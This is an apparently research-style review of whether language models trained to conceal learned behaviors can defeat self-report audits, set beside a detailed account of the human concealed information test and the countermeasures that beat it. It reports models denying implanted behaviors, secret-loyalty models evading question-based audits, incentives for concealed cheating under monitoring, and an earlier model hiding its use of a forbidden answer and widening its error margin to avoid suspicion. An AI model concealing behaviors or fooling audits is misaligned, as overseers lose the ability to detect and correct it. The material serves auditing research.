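# Can a Model Trained to Conceal a Behavior Defeat Self-Report Elicitation?

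## What a self-report audit asks and what would defeat it

In a self-report audit, auditors ask a language model what it has learned to do. Developers want such a method because they can test a model in thousands of situations and still miss the one that triggers a bad behavior, and they can search the training data only if they have it. Self-report elicitation, meaning any method that gets a model to state a learned behavior in words, would be quicker. However, training that instils a behavior can also train the model not to admit it.

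In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) instructed an ordinary chat model to act as a deceptive auto mechanic who plays down car safety problems, then trained a copy of the model to produce similar answers. A driver who asks the copy about grinding brakes might hear that there is no hurry to fix them. An auditor who doesn't know about this training might ask the copy, "Do you have any unsafe behaviors?" A correct answer would be that it downplays car safety problems. Shenoy and colleagues can elicit such answers with an introspection adapter, a small add-on trained to make models describe their learned habits. Without the adapter, the verbalization rate (the share of answers to general questions that correctly describe the implanted behavior) stayed below 10% across three sizes of the open model Qwen3.

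Concealment training is extra training that teaches a model not to admit a behavior it still shows. Whether it can defeat a self-report audit depends on what it changes inside the model.

### How a habit gets into a model

A language model consists mostly of weights, which Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes as large tables of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers until the model's output resembles the examples it receives. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller, more targeted set of examples. If this teaches the model a rule, such as "play down car safety", the rule is spread across the numbers rather than written down.

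Fine-tuning need not touch the original tables. A LoRA adapter is a small set of added weights that changes a model's behavior while the original weights stay fixed. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, set out the arithmetic. Where a layer of the model would multiply its input x by a table W with d rows and k columns, the adapted layer computes

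h = (W + (α/r) BA) x

Here B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and α is a scaling constant. Training changes only A and B, which together have r(d + k) numbers, far fewer than the dk in the full table when the rank r is small. For a 4,096 by 4,096 table, a rank-1 adapter has 8,192 numbers, compared with nearly 17 million in the full table. Adapters can also be added together. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained a hidden behavior into one adapter and resistance to confessing it into a second, then summed the two.

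Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read one property from them. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) use a typical one in *Can LLMs Introspect?*. The model reads short statements about people's actions, some wrong ("I told my baby I hated her when she cried") and some harmless, and a logistic regression learns to tell the two apart from the activations alone. Probes appeal to auditors because they don't need the model's cooperation, but they show only that the activations contain the information. Singh and colleagues point out that a sentiment classifier also reads a model's internal states, and nobody concludes from this that the model is inspecting its own sentiments.

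The deceptive mechanic is also a model organism, which is a model deliberately given a known behavior so that auditors can check their methods' findings against it. Without such models, nobody could tell whether an audit that found nothing had missed something. But they are somewhat artificial. A behavior trained into a model with a few hundred examples may be unusually easy to detect in its activations, so researchers who want realistic tests have to dilute those examples with unrelated training data.

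### Behavior, information and report

A model's behavior, the information about that behavior in its activations, and its answers to questions about it can each differ from the others. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, built a model in which all three can be observed. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, on 500 first-person questions about matters such as health and lifestyle, with answers that always suited a user of one gender. Further examples trained it to deny having any information about the user's gender. On test questions whose right answer depends on the user's gender, it did about as well as an unaltered model given the gender in its instructions. When asked directly, it replies that it has no information about the user's gender, yet the activations behind that denial show strong traces of "female". The published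 illustrations are cherry-picked, as Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge, but similar readings also helped a second model guess the gender.

If concealment training removes the behavior, the model has nothing left to conceal. If it blocks only the report, an auditor with access to the activations can still read information about the behavior from them. The concealed information test relies on the same gap between knowledge and report when it looks for signs of recognition in people who deny knowing a detail. The bad case for auditors is a model that keeps the behavior but loses the readable information about it, because questions and probes would then both fail.

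Cywiński and colleagues start from the premise that a model must represent a secret internally in order to act on it. This is hard to dispute for a single fact, such as a user's gender, but less clear for a habit. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) suggest in *Strangers to Themselves* that a tendency that shows up across many situations may exist only as a policy in the weights, which no single pass of text through the model represents. Suppose a model acting as a mechanic has a concealed habit of reassuring users about their cars. When it answers a question about brakes, something in its activations must tip the answer towards reassurance. When it answers a general question about its habits, its activations may contain nothing about cars. If so, an auditor's chances of finding the habit would depend on what the model was reading when she measured its activations.

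A model can also fail to report information it has without concealing anything. *Knowing Without Naming*, a 2026 study of the tip-of-the-tongue state in language models, compares several signals of whether a model will manage to produce a word. A probe on the model's internal states predicted this better than chance, but the model's own stated rating, on a scale from 0 to 100, did not. Attributing a failure to report to concealment training therefore requires comparing the same model before and after that training. Sheshadri and colleagues made this comparison and found that their models often confessed readily before the concealment training and far less often after it, while still showing the implanted behaviors more strongly than an untrained model.

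### Three degrees of defeat

Defeat can mean different things, and an experiment that demonstrates one of them may have no bearing on another. It comes in three degrees:

1. **Silence.** The model names no behavior. It refuses, talks about something else, or says that it has no unsafe habits.
2. **False report.** The model names a behavior it does not have. The mechanic confesses to adding spelling mistakes.
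3. **Indistinguishable report.** The model names its real behavior, but under the same questioning, models without that behavior name it just as often.

A flat denial is also false, but it belongs with silence because it gives the auditor nothing to check. She should expect the same answer from a model with nothing to confess. Denial is also common in models that nobody has trained to conceal. Blandfort and Pawar asked Llama 3.3 70B how often it would abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back, and it predicted 0% for every subject they tested. Across six evaluations in which a high rate means harm, twelve models put their own rates 0.15 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than the rates they gave for AI agents in general. Since some silence occurs without concealment training, only the increase above that level should be attributed to the training.

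A false report does more damage, at least for a while, because it misdirects the investigation. But the auditor can test it by giving the model some text to correct and counting the mistakes. When the tests find no problem, she has lost time and perhaps her confidence in the method.

The indistinguishable report is the least intuitive of the three because the model has told the truth. An admission's strength as evidence depends on how likely it is from a model with the habit compared with a model without it. If the mechanic says in 30% of its answers that it plays down car safety, and a harmless model questioned in the same way says the same in 30% of its own, the ratio is one and the auditor learns nothing from the admission. This is a problem for introspection adapters. Shenoy and colleagues found that, on models without any specially trained behavior, the adapter tends to describe habits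 from its own training set. Such a hallucinated report, a confident self-report of a behavior the model does not have, wrongly implicates the harmless model and also weakens a true admission as evidence against a model that does have the behavior.

### Where concealment comes from

Most of the experimental evidence concerns concealment that researchers deliberately trained into models as a test. The researchers know what the hidden behavior is, can measure whether it survives the concealment training, and can keep a copy of the model from before that training. They aim to give auditors a hard but fair target, which is somewhat easier than the hardest one anyone could build.

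A hostile party who controls a model's weights has no reason to give an audit a fair chance. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026), a study of the security of fully transparent models, lists several such parties, including someone who tampers with a model's weights and passes the result off as the original, an insider with access to the training process, and a developer who is malicious from the start. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper, describes what they might want, which is a model that advances the interests of a particular person or state without disclosing this to operators, auditors or users. According to the paper, it is already possible to train simple secret loyalties into open-weight models so that they escape audits limited to questions and answers. Such a party can also study the published audits before tampering with or training a model.

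The remaining source is ordinary training, with nobody intending concealment at all. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, shows with a simple mathematical model how this could come about. A system earns a reward of 1 for completing a task and can cheat at a cost k. Developers notice the cheating and respond with a penalty: whenever a monitor detects a cheat, the reward is forfeit. Let the monitor catch open cheating with probability d_O and concealed cheating with the lower probability d_K, and let concealment cost a further c. Open cheating then pays 1 − d_O − k and concealed cheating pays 1 − d_K − c − k, so concealment is the better bet whenever

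d_O − d_K > c

For example, if the monitor catches 90% of open cheats and 40% of concealed ones, and each cost is 0.05, open cheating yields 0.05 and concealed cheating yields 0.50. On a task the system cannot solve honestly, training will favor concealed cheating over giving up, which yields nothing, until the monitor catches more than 90% of concealed cheats. On tasks the system is confident of solving, Hochberg finds that the same penalty can restore honest work.

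This derivation concerns hiding from a monitor during training, and a model that has learned to do that might still answer truthfully when an auditor asks. More direct evidence comes from the system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes a few rare episodes observed in earlier versions of the model. In one, the model accidentally found an answer it had been told not to look up, used it, did not disclose this, and widened its stated margin of error to avoid suspicion. Internal features that the researchers associate with avoiding suspicion were active at the time. Anthropic did not see this behavior in the final version.

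Results from concealment that researchers planted deliberately apply only by inference to concealment that comes from an adversary or from ordinary training. A determined adversary should produce stronger concealment than a researcher with a fixed recipe, but ordinary training may well produce weaker concealment because it does not specifically target auditors' questions.

### Why anyone expected a model to answer

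The main reason to think a fine-tuned model can say anything about its fine-tuning comes from *Tell Me About Yourself* (Betley, Bao and colleagues, 2025). They fine-tuned some models on economic choices that were always risky and others on choices that were always safe. The training examples contained the choices but never described the policy. When asked about themselves afterwards, the models trained on risky choices described themselves as risk-seeking. Betley and colleagues call this behavioral self-awareness. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) quotes another example, in which a model trained on insecure code can state, "The code I write is insecure".

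Bozoukov and colleagues repeated the experiment with a rank-1 adapter on a single layer, about the smallest adapter possible. In a typical example, the model learned to prefer a 50% chance of a large reward to a smaller certain one, and was then asked questions such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" They classed as self-aware every answer on risk, 85% of those on insecure code, and between 56% and 66% of those in a game where the model tries to make the user say a certain word. Adding one fixed vector to the activations reproduced nearly the whole effect. The model may therefore be answering without introspection, since a constant push towards "risk" would tilt both its choices and the word it picks for itself. The vectors for risk and insecure code also had almost nothing in common, which is evidence against the model having a general ability to describe itself.

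Earlier evidence had suggested something closer to a faculty of introspection. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) counts a fact as introspective if a model reports it correctly and a stronger model, given the first one's training data, does not. To test this, Binder and colleagues trained models to answer hypothetical questions about their own output, such as what the second character of their reply to a prompt would be, or whether they would have picked the more wealth-seeking option. They then trained other models on the same facts about the first models' behavior. On new tasks, Llama 70B predicted its own behavior with 48.5% accuracy, while the more capable GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 31.8% and leveled off at about 35% however much data it received. GPT-4o predicted its own behavior with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. After further fine-tuning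 changed GPT-4o's behavior, its predictions matched the new behavior more often than the old.

The advantage had limits that matter to an auditor. It held for short answers but vanished for long ones such as stories and reviews. It also vanished when the task was to predict whether Llama would give way to a user's doubts, where Llama was 74.5% accurate and GPT-4o was 76.5% accurate. Later work has not settled how much of the remaining advantage is real. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the objection that models predict similar models well, and that a model is most similar to itself. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) applied Binder's test to two smaller models and found no advantage, but *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own behavior predict it better than other models' explanations do. The textbook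 *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the results mixed, which seems right.

Blandfort and Pawar report the least encouraging result. They asked twelve models to predict their own behavior in nine evaluations, and the correlation between prediction and behavior was 0.04. Showing the models the exact test questions raised it to 0.24, but asking the same models about AI agents in general did just as well, at 0.28. However, these evaluations tested tendencies that the models picked up throughout training, while the auditor of a fine-tuned model is looking for something narrower and more recent, closer to the risky choices Betley studied. The auditor also does not need introspection in Binder's strict sense. A true report is equally useful to her if an outsider could have worked it out from the training data, because she usually does not have that data, which is why she asks the model.

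## How the concealed information test works in people

Police face a problem like the auditor's when a suspect says he knows nothing about a crime. In the concealed information test (CIT), an examiner presents a true detail of the crime among equally plausible false ones. If the suspect's body or brain reacts more strongly to the true detail than to the others, the examiner infers that he knows it. The suspect doesn't have to lie for this to work, and *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts* notes that he doesn't even have to answer.

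### One test, step by step

*Broadening the Use of the Concealed Information Test in the Field* (Matsuda, Ogawa and Tsuneoka, 2019) describes how Japanese police examiners run the test. Suppose someone has stolen a ring from a shop, and the police have not made public what was taken. The examiner first asks the suspect what he knows about the theft and drops any question whose answer he says he knows. She attaches sensors for skin conductance, breathing, heart rate and pulse. She then has him pick a playing card and reads out several numbers, including the one on his card, to see how he reacts to a number she knows he recognizes.

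Next she asks what the thief took and offers five answers, 20 to 30 seconds apart: a necklace, an earring, a watch, a brooch, a ring. An innocent person doesn't know which answer is right, so he should react to the ring about as much as to the rest. The examiner usually goes through the list three to five times, changing the order in case an item's position affects the reaction. She compares the suspect's reactions only with each other, because some people react much more strongly than others to everything. A full examination usually has four to seven questions like this, each about a different detail, such as the time of the theft or where in the shop the ring lay.

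The traditional scoring method, which the psychologist David Lykken introduced in 1959, gives the true item two points each time it draws the largest reaction in a round and one point each time it draws the second largest. Over five rounds, a suspect who reacts at random to the five items will average 3 points out of 10. But the method awards points even in rounds where no reaction stands out. Matsuda and colleagues propose an effect size instead:

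d = (M_true − M_false) / s

Here M_true is the mean reaction to the ring, M_false is the mean reaction to the other items, and s is the pooled standard deviation of the reactions. They reverse the sign for measures that fall when a person recognizes an item, such as heart rate, and average d over all the measures.

Matsuda and colleagues tried this method on data from 152 people, 80 of whom had stolen a ring in a mock crime. They counted an average d above 0.3 as recognition and one below 0.1 as no recognition, which left 20.4% of cases undecided. Among the rest, the method identified 86.4% of the people who knew about the ring and cleared 94.6% of those who didn't. Examiners who judged the same recordings by eye did about equally well. Since the cut-offs were chosen using these same people, the method would probably do somewhat worse on new cases.

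### What the reactions reflect

The main explanation for the bodily reactions is the orienting response, a shift of attention towards something new or significant. Only the thief finds "ring" more significant than any other piece of jewelry. When he hears it, his skin conductance rises, his breathing becomes shallower and his heart slows. *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test* (Ben-Shakhar, 2012) finds good support for this account because the reactions fade with repetition, as orienting responses do, and grow when the true item comes up less often. However, the heart can stay slow for 15 seconds, while an orienting response should slow it for no more than about 5, so part of the reaction may come from the suspect holding back a response.

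The P300 is a rise in the brain's electrical activity that electrodes on the scalp pick up roughly 300 to 800 milliseconds after an item appears. Murphy and Rissman (2020), in *Evidence of memory from brain data*, describe it as a response to stimuli that are "rare, recognized, and meaningful". A P300 test therefore needs several false items for each true one, so that the true item is rare. Knappe, Ullsperger and Kirschner (2025), in *Decoding deception with the P300*, add a second possible cause, the mental effort of suppressing knowledge, and think both probably contribute.

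The test can use reaction time, which can be measured without sensors. A significant item holds a person's attention and takes longer to process, so a false "no" tends to be slower. In *Combining Blink, Pupil, and Response Time Measures in a Concealed Knowledge Test*, Seymour, Baker and Gaunt (2013) had students study six faces and then deny knowing them. The denials took 1,086 milliseconds on average, compared with 740 milliseconds for faces the students had never seen.

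They also recorded the students' eyes. Pupils widen with mental effort and emotional arousal, and here they were about a tenth of a millimeter wider for the familiar faces. People tend to blink less while they process something relevant and more once they have finished. Eye movements presumably reflect the extra checking that a false answer requires, but there is less evidence that they reveal deception. Two earlier experiments that Seymour and colleagues cite measured both eye movements and pupil size while people answered true-or-false questions. On average, the combined measures correctly identified 80% of the liars and wrongly flagged 13% of the truthful people.

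### The chance of a false accusation

Suppose that a test has five questions with five alternatives each, and that the examiner counts how often the true detail draws the strongest reaction. For an innocent suspect the chance is 1 in 5 on each question. The chance that it happens on all five is

0.2^5 = 0.00032

or about 1 in 3,100. If the examiner accepts four out of five, the chance becomes

5 × 0.2^4 × 0.8 + 0.2^5 = 0.00672

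or about 1 in 150. She can therefore set the risk to innocent people in advance, through the number of questions and the score she requires. But a stricter rule also lets more guilty people go. If a thief had an 80% chance of reacting most strongly to the true detail on each question, a rule of five out of five would catch him 33% of the time and a rule of four out of five 74% of the time.

The calculation assumes that all the alternatives are equally plausible to an innocent person, which is hard to arrange. *It's a match!?*, a study of how to choose the alternatives, gives the example of a bank robber who might have fled by train, bike, taxi, car or bus. Many innocent people would probably guess the car. If such guesses gave every true detail a 50% chance of drawing the strongest reaction, an innocent suspect would react most strongly to the true detail on at least four of five questions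 19% of the time. Private associations can also distort a question. For example, someone who has just bought a watch may react to the word "watch". Japanese examiners ask about such associations beforehand and replace the item or discard the question.

It also assumes that the questions are independent, so that a reaction to one true detail does not make a reaction to the next more likely. A newspaper report that mentions the ring may also give the time and place of the theft, and an innocent reader could then react to all three. If the five reactions always occurred together, the chance of five out of five would be 0.2 instead of 0.00032.

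### The ordinary polygraph interview

In the comparison question technique, the most common polygraph method worldwide, the examiner asks about guilt directly. The examiner might ask "Did you rob the Mart last night?" and compare the suspect's reaction with their reaction to a vaguer question, such as "Did you ever take something that did not belong to you?" In theory, the accusation worries a guilty person more than the vaguer question does, and an innocent person does not show this difference. The examiner thus infers lying from arousal. Ben-Shakhar objects that no bodily response is specific to lying, and that in a real investigation the accusation may agitate an honest suspect as much as a guilty one.

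*The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (National Research Council, 2003), a review by the US National Academies, concluded that polygraph tests about a specific incident can tell lies from truth at rates "well above chance, though well below perfection" in people untrained in countermeasures. It also judged most of the research to be low quality and said that accuracy was probably lower in real investigations than in the studies.

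The National Research Council was most critical of using the polygraph to screen employees, where examiners have no particular incident in mind and ask general questions such as "Have you engaged in an act of sabotage?" An auditor who asks a model whether it has any unsafe behaviors is asking the same kind of question. The council considered a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, including 10 spies, and a test more accurate than the polygraph is likely to be. If the test were sensitive enough to catch 8 of the spies, it would also fail 1,598 loyal employees.

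This verdict is still disputed. *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019) reviewed later research and found that the 2003 conclusions still held. In *A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of the Comparison Question Polygraph Test* (2021), Honts, Thurber and Handler pooled 138 datasets and concluded that the technique can be accurate, although they accept that problems within the profession lower its accuracy in the field. One of the three works for Converus, a lie-detection company.

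The CIT's advantage over the comparison question test comes more from its logic than from any proven difference in accuracy. The National Research Council scored both methods on an accuracy index where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The median was 0.88 for 13 concealed information tests and 0.85 for 37 comparison question tests, a difference that was not statistically significant. An examiner using the CIT can calculate the chance that an innocent person will fail, at least when the test's assumptions hold, whereas nobody knows the error rate of the comparison question test.

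### How accurate the test is

In Lykken's first experiment, which used skin conductance alone, the test detected 88% of the people who had committed a mock crime and implicated none of the innocent. Average accuracy in later studies is a little lower. Matsuda and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of laboratory studies in which the test wrongly implicated 4.1% of people without the knowledge and missed 19.4% of those with it. Seymour and colleagues cite similar rates from another analysis, 4% and 17%.

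On the same scale from 0.5 to 1, skin conductance scores 0.85, respiration 0.77 and heart rate 0.74. For the P300, Knappe and colleagues pooled 54 studies and found an average effect size of 1.59, which they converted to 0.87. That is hardly better than skin conductance, and results vary so much between studies that Knappe and colleagues would expect a new one to fall anywhere between 0.59 and 0.98. Some of the pooled studies had people use countermeasures, which lowers the average. Most P300 studies include no innocent participants, so researchers often have to simulate scores for them.

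Ben-Shakhar reports that skin conductance tests with at least six questions had an average effect size of 1.99, compared with 1.45 for shorter ones. People with an incentive or instructions to avoid detection were easier to detect than people without, with average effect sizes of 1.89 and 1.45. Wanting to hide something does not by itself help a person hide it, and may even strengthen their reaction by making the true detail more significant to them.

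### Leaked details and poor memory

All these figures come from laboratories, where researchers can ensure that the guilty know the details and the innocent do not. In real cases, an innocent suspect may have learned the details from the news or from his own interrogation. Examiners have tried asking "Did you kill Mr. X with a gun?" instead of "Was Mr. X killed with a gun?", so that only the guilty would be lying when they said no. In one experiment this reduced false accusations, but 50% of informed innocent people were still accused, and in another it made no difference. Ben-Shakhar concludes that examiners should not use the test once the details have leaked.

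A culprit may never have noticed a detail or may have forgotten it. One or two weeks after a mock crime, people still react to central details such as the weapon, but often not to peripheral ones such as a picture on the wall. Gamer and Berti (2012), in *P300 amplitudes in the concealed information test are less affected by depth of processing*, found that skin conductance depends more than the P300 on how thoroughly a person took in a detail. Ordinary memories can be enough for a P300 test. Meixner and Rosenfeld (2014), in *Detecting Knowledge of Incidentally Acquired, Real-World Memories*, used details of people's everyday activities and separated 12 people who had the memories from 12 who did not, without error. Still, a negative result is weak evidence of innocence, because the test detects memory of a detail and a guilty person may not remember it.

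### The test in police work

By 2012 researchers had published only two studies of the test's accuracy in real criminal cases, both with the Israeli police. False accusations were as rare as in the laboratory, at 2% in one study and 5% in the other, but the examiners missed 42% and 20% of the guilty, respectively. Ben-Shakhar thinks poor practice may explain the misses. The examiners asked only about two questions per suspect, straight after a comparison question interview, when the suspects' reactions may already have faded.

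Japan is the only country that uses the test on a large scale. About 100 examiners there carry out about 5,000 examinations a year (Osugi, 2012, *Daily application of the Concealed Information Test*). American investigators say they can seldom find enough suitable details, and by one estimate the test could have been used in 13.1% of FBI polygraph cases. Ben-Shakhar doubts this explanation, given Japan's decades of routine use, and suspects that habit explains more, since only 5 of the 20 certified polygraph schools in the United States formally teach the test.

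*The Concealed Information Test in the Laboratory Versus Japanese Field Practice* (2015) notes that laboratory researchers usually combine all the questions into one verdict of guilty or innocent, while Japanese examiners judge each question separately. For example, a suspect who recognizes the time and place of a ring's theft but not where the ring lay may only have driven the thief there. Judging questions separately tells investigators more, but it loses the protection against error that comes from combining them, so examiners have to repeat each question several times. Laboratory accuracy figures therefore come from a rather different test. Japanese courts discuss only a few of the results each year, and mostly ask whether the suspect could have learned or guessed the detail innocently.

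Japanese police also use a version of the test, the searching CIT, to look for details they don't know themselves. For example, an examiner looking for a missing woman names several cities and watches for a response that stands out. Matsuda and colleagues simulated such a search with their ring data by treating the true item as unknown. With a cut-off strict enough to avoid false accusations, more than half of the cases were inconclusive. In the remaining cases, the test identified the ring for 64% of the people who knew about it. An auditor who doesn't know what a model has learned would similarly have to list possible behaviors, and the real one might not be on the list. Japanese examiners end their list with "Another city?" to cover this possibility, but a reaction to that item shows only that they need a new list.

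## What happens when people are trained to beat the test

Volunteers in laboratory tests usually want to pass but have no method for doing so. A countermeasure is anything an examinee does on purpose to spoil a test's result. Simple instructions in countermeasures have enabled most guilty people to beat some measurements but have barely reduced the accuracy of others.

### Closing the gap from either side

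The concealed information test compares a suspect's reaction to the true item with his reactions to neutral ones. A thief who stole a ring can therefore try to hide the theft by reacting more strongly to the other jewelry or less strongly to the ring. In the effect size that Matsuda and colleagues use, (M_true − M_false) / s, the first strategy raises M_false and the second lowers M_true.

Raising reactions is the easier strategy because the thief doesn't have to deal with every neutral item. Under Lykken's scoring, the ring earns points only when it draws one of the two largest reactions in a round, so it scores nothing if he reacts more strongly to two of the four other items. A total of zero wouldn't look very strange, because an innocent person who reacts at random has a 60% chance of giving the ring no points in any one round, and so an 8% chance of giving it none in five.

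Damping is harder to direct at a particular item. Elaad and Ben-Shakhar (1991), in *Effects of mental countermeasures on psychophysiological detection in the guilty knowledge test*, had some people detach themselves mentally from the true item only, and others from the whole test. *Frequent Countermeasure Usage by Narcissistic Examinees in the Concealed Information Test* (Elaad and Zvi, 2019) later summarizes the results: detaching from the true item alone made people easier to detect by skin conductance, while detaching from the whole test made them harder to detect. The first result makes some sense, since a person who tries not to react to one word has to watch for it.

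Honts (1987), in *Interpreting Research on Polygraph Countermeasures*, draws a related distinction between countermeasures that change a person's general state, such as drugs, and those applied at a specific point, such as biting the tongue. A drug that weakened all reactions in proportion would not change their ranking by strength, so most research on the concealed information test has concentrated on countermeasures applied at specific points, especially on the neutral items.

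### Skin conductance and breathing

Two experiments from 1996 set the pattern for later work. In *Psychophysiological detection through the guilty knowledge technique*, Ben-Shakhar and Dolev (1996) ran a mock crime with four groups: innocent people, guilty people given no instructions, guilty people taught a countermeasure, and guilty people taught it who could also practice it. The countermeasure was to recall an emotional situation from one's past and imagine being in it whenever a neutral item came up. Skin conductance detected guilt significantly less well in both trained groups, and practice made no difference. But the countermeasure had no effect on respiration line length, the length of the line that a breathing sensor traces in a fixed time. This line gets shorter as breathing becomes shallower or slower.

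Honts, Devitt and colleagues (1996), in *Mental and Physical Countermeasures Reduce the Accuracy of the Concealed Knowledge Test*, tested 40 people with standard field equipment and offered them money for a truthful result. Some guilty participants learned to press their toes to the floor, and others to count backward by sevens. Both methods lowered the test's accuracy, toe pressing more than counting. Ben-Shakhar notes in his review that breathing measurements stayed reliable here too, but he considers mental countermeasures potentially the most harmful because an examiner cannot see them.

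Breathing is the robust measure, which is odd because people can control their breath at will but cannot directly control their sweat glands. *The Effects of Mental Countermeasures on Psychophysiological Memory Detection* (2023) proposes that skin conductance mainly reflects orienting, which a person can produce on demand by thinking of something significant. Breathing and heart rate would instead reflect an attempt to hold arousal down, which a guilty person seems to make without choosing to. The preregistered experiment tried one countermeasure against each process. The classical countermeasure again weakened the skin conductance effect, but a new one designed to interfere with holding arousal down changed neither breathing nor heart rate.

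In most of these studies the researchers told people which items to act on, but Elaad and Zvi let the examinees choose. They gave 241 students an invented murder case, assigned 161 of them the role of murderer, and told 120 of the murderers that they could confuse the polygraph by falsely answering "yes" to neutral items as often as they liked. Those 120 students did so 14 times on average.

Elaad and Zvi measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen guilty person scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent one, so 0.5 is guessing. Skin conductance had an AUC of 0.81 without the countermeasure and 0.78 with it. The figures were 0.81 and 0.74 for finger pulse, and 0.68 and 0.72 for breathing. None of these differences was statistically significant, although average reactions to the true details did shrink for skin conductance and pulse. People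 who choose for themselves may reduce accuracy less than people who follow a researcher's plan, or openly saying "yes" may be a weaker countermeasure than pressing one's toes to the floor. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

### The P300

In 1998, Lykken predicted that brain-wave tests would be harder to beat, arguing that the waves come only a few hundred milliseconds after an item appears and that nobody had shown people could alter them at will. Rosenfeld, Soskins and colleagues (2004) quote this prediction in *Simple, effective countermeasures to P300-based tests of detection of concealed information* and report two experiments that contradict it.

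The P300 depends on an item being rare and meaningful, and in a standard test only two kinds of item qualify: the true detail and a "target" for which the examinee has to press a different button. Distraction does little to change this. Counting backward by sevens had largely failed to beat the test in an earlier study and in a pilot by Rosenfeld and colleagues. They instead had people do something small whenever a neutral item appeared, such as wiggling a toe inside a shoe or imagining a slap from the experimenter. This gave the neutral items a secret meaning, so the true detail no longer stood out.

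In the first experiment, 33 students were split into three groups of 11. Two groups committed a mock theft, and the test covered six details of it. The test detected nine of the 11 thieves who used no countermeasure, but only two of the 11 who used one. It also misclassified one of the 11 innocent students as guilty.

The second experiment tested the same students once a week for three weeks on a single detail, their own birth date. In the first week they used no countermeasure, and the test detected 12 of 13. In the second week they used the countermeasure, and it detected six of 12. In the third week they were told to stop using it, and their reaction times suggest that they did, yet the test still detected only seven of 12. It still detected nine of ten people in a comparison group who took it three times without learning the countermeasure, so boredom with the test doesn't explain the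 low rate. One session of using the countermeasure seems to have lastingly changed how some students responded to their own birth date. Rosenfeld and colleagues did not establish how this happened. The groups were also small: with a dozen people in a group, each person shifts the detection rate by about eight percentage points.

### A protocol built to resist countermeasures

In the standard P300 test, an examinee must recognize each item and decide at the same time whether it is the target. The two tasks compete for attention, which makes the P300 to the true detail smaller and easier to hide. Rosenfeld, Labkovsky and colleagues (2008), in *The Complex Trial Protocol (CTP)*, separated the tasks. The examinee first sees either the true detail or a neutral item and presses the same button for either. A second stimulus follows, and the examinee then presses one button if it is a target and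 another if it is not.

The new protocol has done much better. *Mock crime application of the Complex Trial Protocol (CTP) P300-based concealed information test* reports correct verdicts for 92% of guilty people, innocent people and countermeasure users combined, even though the guilty had learned the true detail only while committing the mock crime. Most of the early evidence came from the laboratory that invented the protocol, and in 2012 Ben-Shakhar asked other laboratories to repeat the work. One such replication, *An independent validation of the EEG-based complex trial protocol with autobiographical data* (Funicelli, White and colleagues, 2021), tested 45 students using surnames as the items. The protocol detected 15 of 16 guilty students without a countermeasure and 14 of 15 with one, and it cleared all 14 innocent students. At least in this case, changing what the examinee had to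 do at the moment of recognition made the same brain response much harder to hide.

### Brain scans and suppressed memories

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity, is a more elaborate measurement than the P300 but no harder to beat. Ben-Shakhar reports that countermeasures cut detection from 100% to 33% in an fMRI experiment by Ganis and colleagues (2011).

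People can also defeat a richer analysis of the scans. Murphy and Rissman describe work with a classifier that learns patterns of activity across the brain, much as a probe learns patterns in a model's activations. When people looked at faces and honestly reported which ones they had seen before, such a classifier told recognized faces from new ones with 83% accuracy. In a later experiment, people tried to conceal their memories by treating familiar faces as new and thinking of somebody each new face resembled. The classifier's accuracy dropped to chance because it had learned to detect the activity of remembering, which people can produce at will.

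The best evidence that damping can work also comes from brain measurements. Murphy and Rissman cite two papers, including one by Bergström and colleagues (2013), which found that people could weaken their P300 response to details of past events by deliberately suppressing the memory. Suppression may not work for general facts, such as one's own name, and changing the task may prevent it. Murphy and Rissman judge that countermeasures only modestly affect well-constructed versions of the complex trial protocol, and that perhaps only highly trained people can use them.

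### Reactions to the verdict

Another approach is to measure something the countermeasure does not affect. In *The effect of mental countermeasures on a novel brain-based feedback concealed information test*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2022) had 60 people steal a ring and 30 others visit the same room without stealing anything. After each test item, the screen showed "+4" if the machine had supposedly detected a truthful answer and "−2" if it had supposedly detected a lie. These verdicts were actually random for the ring and the neutral items.

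A thief cares more about the verdict on the ring than about the verdict on a bracelet, and this shows in a second P300, which follows the verdict instead of the item. Half of the thieves learned to say their own first or last name silently when two of the four neutral items appeared. This made those items more meaningful, but it gave the thieves no reason to care less about whether their lie about the ring had worked. The AUCs for telling thieves from innocent people were:

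| Measure | Without countermeasure | With countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| P300 to the item | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Earlier brain response to the verdict | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| P300 to the verdict | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Both P300s averaged | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| All three averaged | 0.87 | 0.79 |

The rise from 0.80 to 0.86 is probably due to chance, and the evidence that the countermeasure had no effect on the verdict P300 is weak. Still, with the countermeasure, the verdict P300 detected thieves about as well as all three measures together had before it.

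The last two rows are a warning about averages. Once the countermeasure had weakened the P300 to the item, adding it to the verdict P300 made the test worse than the verdict P300 alone. Suppose two measures are independent, with bell-shaped scores of equal spread, and separate guilty from innocent people by d₁ and d₂ standard deviations. Their average then separates them by

(d₁ + d₂) / √2

An AUC of 0.69 corresponds to a separation of 0.70, and an AUC of 0.86 to a separation of 1.53. If the two measures had independent errors, combining them would give a separation of 1.58, or an AUC of 0.87, which is slightly better than the stronger measure alone. The actual AUC was 0.82. This suggests that the two P300s share some of their errors, which is plausible because both come from the same brain, but with 29 usable recordings per group the shortfall could also be chance.

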